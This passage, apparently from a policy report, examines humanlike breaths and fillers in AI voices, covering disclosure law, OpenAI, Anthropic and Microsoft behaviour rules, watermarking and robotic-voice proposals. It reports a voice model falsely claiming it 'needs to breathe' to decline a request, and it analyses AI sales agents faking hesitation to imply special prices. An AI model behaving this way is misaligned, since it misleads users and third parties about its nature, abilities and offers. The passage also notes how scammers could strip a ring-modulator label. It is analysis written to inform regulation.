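It is less clear whether the salon counts as a consumer, because it is selling rather than buying. The FTC has treated small businesses as consumers when someone deceived them, but usually about something they paid for. It would be more likely to act on a sales call to a person's home.

The announced call would probably pass the FTC's test, but consumer law still applies after an AI discloses what it is. Suppose an AI sales agent makes that disclosure and then says, "Um... let me see... I might just be able to do £40," when its standing instruction is to offer everyone £40. The hesitation implies that the customer is getting an unusual concession, which might persuade them to accept. Telling the customer that the speaker is an AI doesn't correct this implied claim about the price. The law already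 covers human salespeople who use the same trick.

A regulator would still need evidence that customers draw this conclusion. When an implied claim isn't clear on its face, the FTC often relies on surveys or expert testimony. It could play one group of customers the offer with the hesitation and another group the offer without it, then ask both whether the price was special. The experiment on synthetic art criticism suggests such a test could detect an effect.

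The timing of disclosure can also matter. Under the FTC's policy statement, a seller may break the law by making first contact deceptively, even if the buyer learns the truth before paying. An agent that hesitates and chats like a person for a minute before disclosing what it is could be challenged on this ground. The penalties are weaker than in Europe because the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first offence under this test alone. It usually has to order the company to stop, and can seek penalties if the company disobeys.

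European consumer law adds restrictions similar to those in the AI Act. The European Commission notes that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading actions and omissions about a product's main characteristics, even when the voice is obviously a machine. Complying with Article 50 therefore doesn't make the rest of a company's conduct lawful. The directive protects only consumers, so it would help the customer who heard the false concession but not the salon that took the booking.

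### Arguments over disclosure rules

Supporters of disclosure argue that people have a right to know what they are dealing with. AB 410's author wrote that the bill "does not ban bots" and only asks for disclosure of a simple fact. Disclosure rules appeal to legislatures mainly because companies stay free to design voices as they like and courts don't have to decide whether a particular breath is deceptive.

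One objection in the United States is that a person who uses a bot to speak may have a constitutional right to do so anonymously. That concern is strongest for political speech on social media and weaker for a company's sales calls, where American courts have long allowed more regulation. Davis Wright Tremaine noted that lawmakers had narrowed SB 1001, seemingly because an earlier version broadly prohibited anonymous bots and might not have survived a court challenge. The narrowing produced the conditions about intent and content that make the law so hard to apply to the unannounced call.

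Business groups fought AB 1609 mainly over its other half, which gives customers a right to reach a human agent, normally within 15 minutes. CalChamber's *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots* (2026) complained of significant operating and compliance costs. Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) called the five-minute response times in an earlier version too rigid. The Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur's *Zbur Bill Guaranteeing Access to Human Customer Service Passes Assembly* (2026) likewise led with endless hold times and "AI loops". The dispute suggests that access to a person costs businesses much more than a sentence of disclosure. It may also be worth more to customers who would otherwise learn that the voice is a machine's but have nobody else to talk to.

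Critics also object that dishonest callers will ignore the rules. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection accepted this, but hoped that announcements from honest callers would teach people how common AI voices are and make them more careful. The announcements could also make people less careful with callers who don't announce themselves. Suppose a salon receives 100 calls from equally human-sounding callers, of whom 50 are people, 40 are law-abiding AI agents and 10 are AI scammers. If nobody makes an announcement, half the callers are human and 10% are scammers. If the law-abiding agents announce themselves, 83% of the 60 remaining callers are human, but 17% are scammers.

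A caller that doesn't announce itself as an AI is now more likely to be a person, but a receptionist would be wrong to think that such a caller is safer. Simulated breaths and "um"s would add to this false reassurance. People therefore need a warning that a caller who discloses nothing may still be a machine or a scammer. Disclosure still helps, because the receptionist faces the same ten scammers with or without it and can now identify 40 machines.

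Another difficulty is how often to repeat the notice. The European Commission wants notices to be proportionate so that people don't start ignoring them, and it thinks one prominent announcement is enough for most conversations. It recommends reminders where the risks are greater, as with AI companions, health advice and users in distress. A reminder helps someone who has forgotten that the voice is a machine's, but the British experiment with chatbot labels suggests that it does little for someone who knows this and is persuaded anyway.

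A legislature could go further and restrict the sounds themselves, but it would have to specify which voices it meant. A ban on synthetic breathing would affect audiobooks, films, and people who have lost their voice and speak through a device. The Commission already exempts assistive voices from the marking duty, on the ground that they don't alter the meaning of what the person wants to say. That reasoning is weaker when the device adds an "um" without the person's knowledge.

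## What AI companies' behaviour documents say about voice

Most disclosure laws let companies make a voice sound as human as they like once they have disclosed that it is a machine's. Some AI companies also set their own rules in *behaviour documents*, their published accounts of how their models should behave. OpenAI has its Model Spec, Anthropic has a constitution for its model Claude, and Microsoft released a draft code in September 2026. Their honesty rules mostly concern what a model tells people, so applying them to a simulated breath takes some interpretation.

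These documents set out what a company wants, which may differ from what its products do. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. But Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" it. If a voice breaks a rule, the company may have meant the rule but failed to train the model to follow it.

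### OpenAI's honesty rules in 2025

In the Model Spec of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the assistant "should not pretend to be human or have feelings", but should still answer pleasantries naturally. In one example, a user who feels a bit sad asks how the assistant is doing. OpenAI approves of a reply in which the assistant says it is "chugging along as always" and is sorry that the user feels down. It rejects a reply in which the assistant says cosmic rays have been flipping its bits and getting it down, because the assistant would be pretending to have feelings. It also rejects a flat statement that a language model has no feelings as unnatural and unempathetic.

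The reply OpenAI approved could still break the rule when spoken. If the voice sighed heavily before saying "chugging along as always", it would suggest the same low spirits as the joke about cosmic rays, but a transcript might show nothing wrong.

Under OpenAI's main honesty rule, the assistant should not, by default, mislead users, developers or third parties. "Third parties" would include a receptionist who answers an AI's phone call. The rule covers making intentionally untrue statements and deliberately withholding important information. A simulated breath is not a statement, and it doesn't withhold information by itself. OpenAI also tells the assistant to avoid "deceptive behavior", a broader phrase that could include sounds.

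OpenAI's note on small talk comes closer to a test for humanlike sounds. The assistant may answer "how are you?" naturally if the answer is neither intended nor likely to make the user think it is human. A breath is unlikely to confuse someone who has opened ChatGPT's voice mode, but it might confuse a receptionist who hasn't been told that the caller is an AI. OpenAI wrote the condition for pleasantries, so applying it to breaths is an inference.

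In the Spec, OpenAI wants the assistant to express doubt when this would or should affect what the user does, with phrases such as "I think" or "I'm not sure". OpenAI ranks a confident right answer above a hedged right one, and a hedged wrong answer above a confident wrong one. If listeners hear an AI voice's "um" as doubt, adding it at random makes right answers worse and wrong answers better by this ranking, so it will do more harm than good if most of the answers are right. An "um" that reflected real doubt would fit the guidance, although OpenAI's examples of how to express doubt are all phrases.

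### OpenAI's voice rules in 2025

The same version of the Spec has a section on audio and video conversations, in which OpenAI wanted spoken replies to be "contextually emotive, as if they are spoken by a human". In another section, it asked for *prosody*, the rhythm and melody of speech, that signals a suitable level of engagement. The remaining audio rules cover accents, reply length, interruptions and users testing their microphones. None mentions breaths, fillers or backchannels.

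OpenAI wrote detailed rules about sound where it saw a problem, and it could have written an equally specific one about breathing. The assistant may speak in a realistic Italian accent if a user asks for one, but not an exaggerated one, and it must not switch accents without being asked.

Telling the assistant to speak "as if" it were human seems to conflict with telling it not to pretend to be human. OpenAI could reply that the second instruction is about what the assistant claims to be, not how it speaks. Similarly, an audiobook narrator can read a frightened character's lines with feeling without claiming to be afraid.

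If the two rules did conflict, the ban on pretending would take precedence, because OpenAI gives it a higher level of authority. The ban is a "user-level" rule, which users and developers can override only with an explicit instruction. The request for humanlike delivery is a "guideline", which context alone can override. So a breath that counted as pretending to be human would break the Spec by default, even though it made the delivery more human. It is unclear from the audio rules whether a breath counts.

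The Spec also discourages frequent reminders such as "as a large language model", because users may find them condescending. This is reasonable for people who know they are using an AI, but it means that a long conversation with a very humanlike voice may include nothing to correct the impression that the speaker is human.

### The rewrite of October 2026

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises honesty and transparency as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about.

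By this standard, a voice shouldn't tell a caller "I'm checking that" before any work has begun, or hesitate over a date it has read from a reliable database. A breath is harder to judge because it suggests something about what the speaker is, a subject the summary doesn't cover. OpenAI would presumably still object to a model that claimed to have a body.

OpenAI also retired much of its detailed style guidance, possibly including the voice rules, which the 2025 Spec introduced as "style guidelines" for audio and video. When OpenAI announced an earlier version, it listed voice conversation with bullet points and code snippets as a matter of formatting and delivery. Constantin reports that most of the style rules have gone, but doesn't mention the ones on voice. OpenAI therefore probably removed some of the voice rules, but it may have kept the request to sound "as if" human.

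The sentence about not pretending to be human is in a similar position, because it appeared in a section on style called "Love humanity". *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the two versions and finds that OpenAI cut this section back but didn't remove it. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objects that loving humanity is not a "style" to retire. The same objection could apply to voice, because whether a machine should sound sad is partly a question of honesty, although OpenAI treated it as a matter of style.

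Mowshowitz finds the new Spec similar to the old one overall, in both philosophy and practice, so it would be surprising if OpenAI now allowed its models to pose as human. The old Spec also made the point in the small talk note in its section on honesty, where a cut to the style rules was less likely to remove it.

Deleting an instruction to sound human would not by itself make a voice sound less human. GPT-Live came out more than three months before the rewrite, and a model that has already learned to murmur will keep murmuring unless OpenAI retrains it or tells it to stop. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. Deciding whether to include a breath may be one of these situations, but a model can make that decision only if it can detect the sound and leave it out.

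### "I need to breathe just like anybody speaking"

*OpenAI's GPT-4o Voice Mode Says It Needs to Breathe*, by Al-Sibai, describes a video posted on Reddit in 2024 in which a user asked ChatGPT's voice mode for some tongue twisters. After it recited them, the user asked it to repeat them much faster and "without taking any breaths or pauses". It said it wished it could, "but I need to breathe just like anybody speaking", and invited the user to try instead.

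The breathing was decorative, but this reply included the false claim that the speaker needed air. A breath alone would not have asserted anything.

The user knew they were talking to software, so the excuse was probably more misleading about what the system could do than about whether it breathed. The model may have been unable to produce speech without breaths, OpenAI may have instructed it to keep a natural pace, or it might have been able to do what the user wanted but didn't try. The excuse hid which of these was true. Under OpenAI's 2025 Spec, written after the episode, the assistant should be forthright about its capabilities. By that standard, the false reason is at least as serious as the false claim about breathing.

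Reddit users disagreed about the cause. One guessed that OpenAI had instructed the model to mimic human speech and avoid unnaturally fast, robotic delivery. Another suggested the training data, and a third replied that training data would make the model perform the task badly, not refuse it. That objection is weak because people asked to talk without a pause often protest that they have to breathe, and a model that learned from human conversation could have learned this excuse as well as how people sound. The video alone can't show which explanation is right.

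The 2025 Spec allows false statements when a user has no reasonable expectation of truth, as when someone asks for invented statistics for a satirical article. Here, the user made a request and was given a reason for the refusal. Even if the reply was meant playfully, the user could reasonably expect that reason to be real.

An honest reply might have been: "I don't need to breathe. The breaths are part of how this voice sounds, and I may not be able to leave them out, but I'll try." The model should then have tried. If it had no information about why its voice breathed, it could have said that too. The voice might well have breathed audibly halfway through this answer, but the words would have corrected any false impression.

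OpenAI's rules clearly cover the sentence in the video, and OpenAI could train a model to stop saying it. The rules give much less guidance on the breaths that prompted the request. A model could learn to explain its simulated breaths accurately when asked and still produce them in every conversation where nobody asks.

### Anthropic's rule against posing as a person

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says the company wants Claude to be helpful while avoiding actions that are "unsafe, unethical, or deceptive". Its standard of honesty is stricter than most people's, ruling out white lies and false impressions that Claude deliberately creates with technically true statements. The standard would therefore rule out a palter such as Mary's answer about her ex-boyfriend's illness.

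Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, quotes a more specific rule. Claude must never "deceive the human into thinking they're talking with a person". It must also never deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know, even while playing an AI with another name.

The rule against denying being an AI applies only once somebody has asked. Breathing audibly isn't a denial, so Claude could do it throughout a call without breaking the rule. If the receptionist then asked, perhaps because of the breaths, "Sorry, are you a real person?", Claude would have to answer truthfully.

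The part about deceiving people is broader, because it can apply even when nobody asks Claude a question and Claude says nothing false. Claude would break the rule if it phoned a salon without identifying itself, used breaths and "um"s to seem human, and the receptionist believed it. The rule as quoted doesn't mention sounds, so this is an inference, but a fairly safe one. The case is less clear if Claude only wrote the words and another company's speech software added the breaths. Claude might not know about the breaths, in which case it could hardly have intended them to deceive anyone.

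The constitution makes an exception for what Anthropic calls "performative assertions". Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, gives the examples of playing devil's advocate and playing another character. A gasp in a story that a user has asked Claude to read aloud would easily qualify. But the exception makes sense only when the listener understands that they are hearing a performance. A company might argue that all of a voice assistant's breaths are performance of this kind, much as Clark and Fischer treat a robot as the depiction of a character, but a customer who hears "Um, Thursday" from a delivery assistant has no reason to think that the doubt belongs to a character.

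Anthropic's "never" is firmer than the corresponding rule in OpenAI's 2025 Spec, which a developer could override with an explicit instruction. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells a bot called Fred to hide that it runs on GPT-4. When a user asks, Fred answers that it isn't sure and is "just a bot named Fred". OpenAI approves of this answer. It doesn't want the model to police the truth of what developers request, but warns that developers who use its models to mislead people may be violating its usage policies. Fred admits to being a bot, so the example doesn't show that OpenAI would let a model claim to be human.

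### Microsoft's draft and the question of feelings

Microsoft published its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct on 14 September 2026. The code sets behavioural boundaries for the company's in-house MAI models (Gibson, 2026, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*). The 37-page draft focuses on keeping advanced AI under human control and is meant to guide the development of models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). The MAI family includes a speech generator, MAI-Voice-2, and the website that hosts the code advertises it as "expressive".

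Two days after the draft appeared, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, published *A warning about 'model welfare'*, which bears more directly on expressive voices. Suleyman (2026) argues that AIs have no feelings and that companies must not train them to act as though they do. Taken literally, this would rule out training a voice assistant to sigh when a user loses their job. But Suleyman was attacking the idea that AIs might deserve rights, and may not have been thinking about tone of voice. The essay is also separate from the code, so it doesn't show that Microsoft's policy bans sighs.

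The companies disagree about whether a model could have feelings, and this affects what they could consistently say about a sigh. For Suleyman, a sympathetic sigh always suggests something false. Anthropic's constitution says the company is unsure whether Claude is a "moral patient", meaning a being whose interests matter morally. OpenAI's 2025 Spec told the assistant not to make confident claims either way about its own consciousness, and marked "No, I am not conscious" as a wrong answer. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could easily call a sigh false on the grounds that machines feel nothing.

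That uncertainty does little to justify a sigh added for effect, though. If a speech program sighs because the text contains bad news, a feeling in the language model didn't cause the sigh, even if the model has feelings. Breaths are a simpler case, because the companies can agree that their models don't need air even if they disagree about consciousness.

Microsoft has another code, which all customers who use its enterprise AI services must follow. It replaced three earlier codes, including one specifically for text-to-speech. Such rules bind the businesses that build products with a model, which matters because a model often has little control over how it sounds.

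### Who controls the voice

A rule for a model can prevent a sound only if the model has some control over that sound. OpenAI recognised this in the 2025 Spec, which applied its content rules to both of ChatGPT's voice modes but its instructions about the finer points of sound only to Advanced Voice Mode, where the model produced the audio itself. In the standard mode, the separate speech system could add a breath that the assistant had not specified and could not detect, even if the assistant followed every rule on honesty.

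The table lists the main arrangements. Its entries are inferences from how the systems work, because the documents don't assign responsibility for individual sounds.

| How the sound arises | What the model controls | Who can most easily change it |
|---|---|---|
| A separate speech program adds it to finished text | The words only | The maker of the speech program, or the developer who chose it |
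| A developer's prompt asks for it | When to make the sound, and possibly whether to comply | The developer |
| An audio model learned it from recordings | The sound is part of its output, but it may be unable to leave it out | The company that trained the model |

The 2025 Spec gives developers a great deal of freedom, because the model is meant to follow their instructions unless a higher rule forbids it. OpenAI has since promoted GPT-Live-1 to developers partly for the control it gives them over how voice agents speak, including custom voices. A developer who asks for frequent "um"s may want a relaxed manner, or may want to stop people noticing that the caller is a machine. The instruction could be the same in both cases, so a model trained to refuse deceptive requests might comply in both. A rule for developers could address the motive, but OpenAI would have to find out what it was.

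Users also have some control. ChatGPT's new voice slows down when asked (Bonifacic, 2026, *ChatGPT's new voice mode will slow down if you tell it to*), and a user who dislikes the fillers could ask for fewer. Someone on a phone call with an AI agent has less control because the agent is working for somebody else.

A company can try to train out sounds that its model learned from recordings. For example, it could have people listen to replies and mark down the ones with misleading sighs. Reviewers need to hear the audio for this to work, because a transcript can omit a murmur. OpenAI's safety tests for GPT-Live began with transcribed conversations. Reviewers who read only transcripts could confirm that a model never claims to have feelings but miss that it sounds heartbroken.

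The case for applying behaviour documents to sounds is strongest for backchannels. A company might reasonably treat a voice's breaths as product design, like a text chatbot's typeface. But GPT-Live chooses many times a second whether to murmur or stay silent, so "mhmm" is the model's own action rather than the work of a separate speech program. Under OpenAI's 2025 Spec, the assistant should be forthright about its actions and knowledge. If a caller mentions an allergy and the model murmurs "mhmm" without having caught it, the model gives a false impression of what it knows.

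GPT-Live's division of labour also complicates rules about uncertainty. If the background model's uncertainty about an answer didn't reach the voice model, the customer would hear a doubtful answer in a confident voice, even if each model had followed the rule as far as its own information allowed.

Companies give their most detailed instructions about breaths, hesitations and similar sounds in developer guides, such as OpenAI's and Phonic's prompting guides. These guides explain how to produce the sounds, but developers who want to know whether using them is honest have to infer that from rules written about words.

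## Proposals for how AI voices should sound

Few laws or company rules govern whether developers give AI voices breaths and hesitations. The writers and companies that have proposed answers disagree mainly about whether a voice should sound artificial or whether it is enough to tell listeners that it is.

### Making machines sound like machines

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan want every talking AI to sound like a robot. In their February 2025 essay *AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic*, published on Schneier on Security, they propose that companies pass synthetic speech through a ring modulator. Sound engineers used this device in the mid-twentieth century to make actors sound like robots, most famously the Daleks in *Doctor Who*.

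A ring modulator multiplies the voice by a steady wave of frequency *c*, which turns each tone of frequency *f* into two new tones, at *f* + *c* and *f* − *c*. A voice with a pitch of 100 Hz contains tones at 100, 200 and 300 Hz and so on, and listeners hear these multiples of 100 as a single voice. A 30 Hz wave turns the 200 Hz tone into a pair at 170 and 230 Hz. Neither is a multiple of 100, so the result sounds rough and metallic.

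Schneier and Raghavan would set a standard frequency between 30 and 80 Hz for the effect and a minimum strength of about 20%. If that means mixing the new tones into the original voice at a fifth of full strength, each new tone has a tenth of the amplitude of the tone it came from. The words and their timing don't change. The effect takes little computing power to produce during a live conversation, and people already associate it with robots. It would also work in any language and on a clip one second long, and unlike a spoken announcement at the start of a call, it would still reach someone who missed the start.

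However, the effect shows only whether the speaker is a human or a machine. A delivery assistant that says "Um, Thursday" through a ring modulator still sounds unsure of the date.

Croucher argues in Newsweek that the robotic voice was a safety feature for decades, because people who heard it knew instantly that nobody was there. Croucher also cites a 2012 paper in which Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research argued that scammers used absurd stories because replying to people took time, and an absurd story put off everyone but the most gullible. Croucher thinks conversational AI lets scammers pursue everyone, because it can hold endless conversations.

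The old warning worked because nobody, including criminals, could make convincing synthetic voices, so a rule that only honest companies follow would not bring it back. Croucher proposes no such rule and repeats the FBI's advice that families agree on a secret word. This works however human the caller sounds, but it doesn't help a receptionist who has never spoken to the caller.

### What a robotic voice would cost

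Schneier and Raghavan write that a ring modulator doesn't make speech harder to understand, but some readers who listened to their samples disagreed. One, who reported some hearing loss, found the stronger sample almost too garbled to follow, and another found it painful through headphones. Several thought it sounded like a bad connection. That is a serious problem on the telephone, because a receptionist who blames the line won't realize the caller is a machine. A few blog comments can't show how common these reactions would be. The proposal needs to be tested with hard-of-hearing listeners on ordinary phone lines.

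The rule could also harm people who have lost their voices and speak through a device. If it covered their devices, it would label them as machines each time they spoke.

A recognisably artificial voice can still be pleasant. *Spoken Language Interaction with Robots* (2020), the report of a workshop for the US National Science Foundation, warns that humanlike voices encourage people to overestimate what a machine can understand. It recommends that many machines sound clearly artificial, and adds that engineers can make high-quality robotic speech. But each company might design a different pleasant robot voice, and listeners would then lose the single, familiar signal that makes the ring modulator attractive.

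Some evidence suggests that people don't need a voice to sound fully human. In the customer-service study by Girard and colleagues, listeners chose a synthetic voice over an actor 36% of the time when asked which they would rather talk to, almost twice as often as when asked which sounded more human. They chose the most popular system about as often as the actors. But all six systems were ordinary commercial voices, so the study doesn't show that people would enjoy talking to an overtly robotic one.

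The most common objection is that criminals would ignore the rule. One of the blog's readers compared it to the "evil bit", an old joke among engineers about requiring malicious internet traffic to label itself. Schneier and Raghavan accept that scammers will evade the rule, but expect most AI speech to come from large companies' services, where it would apply automatically. A scammer using such a service would have to remove the effect. At 20% strength this would be fairly easy, because the modulator multiplies the voice by a known, repeating pattern that never reaches zero, so another program can divide by the same pattern. Block says Dessa runs on a high-end laptop, and anyone with a copy of such a model could leave the modulator out.

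A robotic voice may also do little to make people more careful about what a machine tells them. In *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026), 81 people read descriptions of symptoms, chose one of three diagnoses, heard an AI's recommendation and then chose again. The AI spoke either in an expressive voice, with audible breaths and the German filler "ähm", or in a flat, mechanical one. People changed their diagnosis 45.7% of the time when the AI disagreed with them and 1.2% of the time when it agreed. The type of voice made no significant difference, although listeners found the two very different.

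This result doesn't support the fear that breaths and fillers make people follow a machine's advice, or the hope that a mechanical voice would stop them. However, nobody's health was at stake, and a study of this size could have missed a small effect. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues also describe another reason for machine-like medical voices, from Milford and colleagues, who favour "xenomorphic" (visibly non-human) design so that patients don't confuse an AI with a doctor. The experiment didn't test for that confusion.

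### A natural voice with disclosure

Companies that sell natural conversation take the opposite approach. OpenAI wants working with an AI to feel "as fluid and responsive as working with another person", and Block promotes Dessa in similar terms. This approach lets engineers make a voice sound as human as they can, as long as listeners know it is an AI. People who open ChatGPT's voice mode already know this, and Google's automated callers identify themselves as automated.

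Croucher concedes that natural voices have benefits. Elderly people who phone a health hotline may find them easier to talk to, lonely people may find them comforting, and cheap, realistic voices could let people make productions they couldn't otherwise afford. But some of the savings come from replacing actors and customer service staff, and voices warm enough to reassure elderly callers will also help scammers.

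Block also raises the safety concern that an AI that can't hear emotion might carry on talking to someone in serious pain. This is a good reason to build a model that recognises distress, but a weaker reason to build one that sighs, because a system could detect a caller's sigh and answer in a plain voice. Dessa learned to hear and produce these sounds from the same recordings, so the two abilities might be difficult to separate.

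The main weakness of this approach is that the sounds may still influence people after an announcement, as the calls to truck drivers suggest, and people may still mistake an "um" for doubt.

### Why inaudible watermarks don't help on a live call

A company can also mark a natural-sounding voice in a way that only software can detect, as European law now requires for most synthetic audio. In July 2026, OpenAI began adding a watermark called SynthID to supported GPT-Live audio, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026).

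Google DeepMind, which developed SynthID, explains that the tool first converts the sound wave into a *spectrogram*, a picture of how strong each frequency is at each moment. It then adds the watermark to this picture and turns the result back into sound. People can't hear the changes, but software can still detect them after someone has added noise, compressed the file as an MP3 or changed its speed.

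A receptionist can't hear the watermark, so they would have to record the caller and upload the file. OpenAI's *Content provenance*, a guide for developers, lists a 60-second limit for each audio file. The call would probably be over before the receptionist had a result.

If the tool finds the watermark, that is good evidence that the voice came from OpenAI's software. But finding nothing wouldn't show that the caller is a person, because the voice could also come from another company's AI, or from OpenAI's with a watermark weakened by compression. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* describes a detector, open to anyone, that also covers partners such as OpenAI and NVIDIA. Neither detector would flag a scammer who used a model that adds no watermark.

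Watermarks are harder to detect over telephone lines. Chernin and Fetaya (2026), in *CRAW*, note that existing watermarks added to finished audio fail when the sound passes through neural codecs and denoisers, which compress and clean up audio in ordinary transmission. Rabhi, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *CallShield*, found that four leading watermarks need clips longer than a second and better sound quality than a basic phone line provides. SynthID was not among the four and may do better.

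Rabhi and colleagues built a watermark that works during a call. It hides 25 bits of data in each second of speech and uses them to check that the caller's phone holds a secret key the two sides agreed on earlier. The check takes 63 seconds on average. It could confirm that a call comes from someone's bank, but not whether the speaker is human. It also wouldn't work between a salon and a new customer, who have no shared key.

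### Keeping functional cues and dropping decorative ones

A compromise would be to keep only the sounds that reflect something happening in the system, such as a "hmm" during a real delay, and to remove breaths. No company appears to have adopted this as a general rule, although OpenAI's advice to give spoken updates only when there is work to do comes close. Becca Caddy makes a similar argument in TechRadar, noting that ChatGPT doesn't need a "hmm" to gather its thoughts and that a calculator answers without one.

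The rule is easy to apply when a program triggers the sound. If a voice says "hmm" whenever a lookup takes more than a second, the developer can point to the line of code responsible. A model like Dessa, which learned its sounds from recordings, has no such line, so the developer would need to run an experiment to find out what triggers the sound.

Suppose a developer asks a model the same 1,000 questions twice, slowing down its lookups the second time. The model says "hmm" before 100 answers in the first round and 300 in the second. The delay accounts for about 200 of the 300, and the rest would probably have occurred anyway. Some of those may have another cause, such as the difficulty of the question, which the developer could test by changing the difficulty and keeping the lookup speed constant.

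This would show how much the model's hesitations depend on real events overall, but not whether a particular "hmm" does, so a customer who hears one still wouldn't know whether it was one of the 200.

Breaths raise another problem, because one sound can convey several things. A model trained on human speech may produce breath sounds between phrases, as people do. Each breath then accurately marks a boundary in the sentence but falsely suggests that the speaker has lungs. So it makes more sense to ask whether each thing a sound conveys is true than to classify whole sounds as functional or decorative. A silent pause in the same place could mark the phrase without suggesting a body.

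Removing learned sounds also has drawbacks. A filter could delete breaths from the finished audio, but it would leave gaps. Players of Loddo's shooting game found a voice with silenced breaths less natural. Training on cleaned recordings would avoid the gaps, but the developer would have to remove the sounds from a huge collection of speech and might also remove useful timing.

### Rose's audit of artificial hesitation

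Ralph Rose's *Ethical Considerations in the Use of Disfluencies in AI-Generated Speech*, a 2023 position paper, judges hesitations mainly by what they do for the listener. Rose, of Waseda University in Tokyo, writes about AI tutors but thinks the method would also suit customer service and other uses. It adapts five principles of AI ethics from Floridi and Cowls into a checklist called the Disfluency Instrumentality Audit:

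- Beneficence: the hesitation should help the student reach a learning goal.
- Non-maleficence: it should not distract, irritate or otherwise harm the student, even if it also helps.
- Autonomy: the student should be able to switch it off, and should not feel pressure to hesitate in return.
- Justice: it should not seem to mock the student or talk down to them.
- Explicability: the designers should be able to explain why the system hesitates, and should answer for it.

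People can explain an "um" by saying they were deciding what to say next. Rose thinks an AI's designers usually can't give that explanation, so they need another, such as a benefit to the student. If the model learned the hesitation from recordings, the designers should look for problems in the training data. If software inserted it or filtered out others, they should look in the rules the software followed.

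Rose then applies the audit to three imagined tutors. The first teaches a language and hesitates before new vocabulary to draw attention to it. Rose approves, provided students can turn the hesitations off. The second gives lectures and has picked up hesitations from its training data, which consists of recordings of people the students' age. It fails the audit because the benefit is doubtful, some students may find it condescending, and the designers can offer little justification beyond the training data. The third gradually matches its hesitations to each student's own to build a sense of solidarity. Rose places it in a "gray zone" and says students should be able to turn its hesitations off too.

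The audit and the rule about functional cues can give opposite answers. The language tutor's "um" passes the audit even though it is decorative, since the system doesn't need time to find the word. Rose is wary of replacing a loading icon with an "um" whenever the system stalls, although that "um" would be functional. Network delays can occur anywhere in a sentence, so the hesitations might seem random and irritating, and students might copy them.

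The position of an "uh" matters because listeners use it as a clue to where a clause begins. In one of Rose's examples, they follow "While the man hunted uh the deer ran into the woods" more easily than the same sentence with "uh" after "deer". If a stalled connection triggers the "uh", it could fall in either place. This objection is weaker for delays before an answer starts, where most participants in the virtual-reality experiment preferred humanlike fillers to an icon.

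The five principles do not include honesty, although Rose acknowledges that artificial hesitations might look like manipulation. This omission affects the first verdict, in which Rose sees no potential harm in the language tutor's hesitations. An "um" made a synthetic art critic sound much less certain, so a student might wonder whether the tutor has the right word. The tutor could avoid this by explaining at the start that it pauses before words worth remembering.

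### Letting the listener choose

An off switch could serve many people besides students. It would let people remove "hmm" if it irritates them or keep it if they find fluent speech tiring. Choosing would also teach people that the sounds are stylistic, since a user who turns on a setting called "Add hesitations for style" has good reason not to take the next "um" as doubt.

ChatGPT already lets users choose from nine voices, and they can ask the voice to stay quiet and listen. OpenAI also kept its older voice modes available when it launched GPT-Live, though mainly for features the new model lacked. In TechRadar, Caddy recommends trying another voice if one is annoying. But each voice combines an accent, a manner and a set of habits. Vale, for example, said "hmmm" less often than Maple but often said a drawn-out "yeah" or "sure". A user who likes Maple's accent but not its fillers needs separate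 controls for hesitations, listening sounds and breaths.

Most people never change a default, so the company would still decide what they hear. People may also choose the voice that makes them least careful. In the survey that KU News reported, the link between enjoying an assistant and seeing less risk in it grew stronger as people became more comfortable, according to Andrew Chen. The option also doesn't help someone who answers a call from another person's AI, unless the AI offers a plainer voice during the call.

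### Three cases

The table compares the proposals for a cold call to a stranger's home, an assistant that someone uses every day, and an audiobook.

| Proposal | Cold call | Daily assistant | Audiobook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring modulator | Identifies honest callers throughout; criminals leave it out | Tells users what they already know; may be tiring or hard to follow | Spoils the performance |
| Natural voice with disclosure | Works if the caller is honest and the listener hears the announcement | User knows it is a machine but may misread an "um" | Works well with a clear label |
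| Functional cues only | Removes false hesitation but doesn't identify the machine | Makes a "hmm" a useful sign of a delay | Would remove gasps that belong to the story |
| Listener's choice | Listener has no settings to change | Works well with separate controls | Buyer can pick another narrator |
| Inaudible watermark | May help afterwards if someone recorded the call | Adds little | Can help identify an unlabelled synthetic narrator |

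A company can combine several of these proposals. A sales agent could say that it is an AI and avoid fake hesitation, while a daily assistant could use only functional cues by default and let its user add others. The proposals don't protect anyone from a criminal who ignores them, so a secret word or shared key remains useful.

Audiobooks are the hardest case for the ring modulator. Schneier and Raghavan want the effect on all talking AIs and demonstrated it on an AI-generated podcast, so they apparently don't mean to exempt recorded programmes. Few people would want to hear a ten-hour novel that way. But if audiobooks were exempt, a short clip of a natural-sounding voice could come from an AI narrator whose publisher had followed the rule, and listeners could no longer identify every compliant AI voice by its sound.
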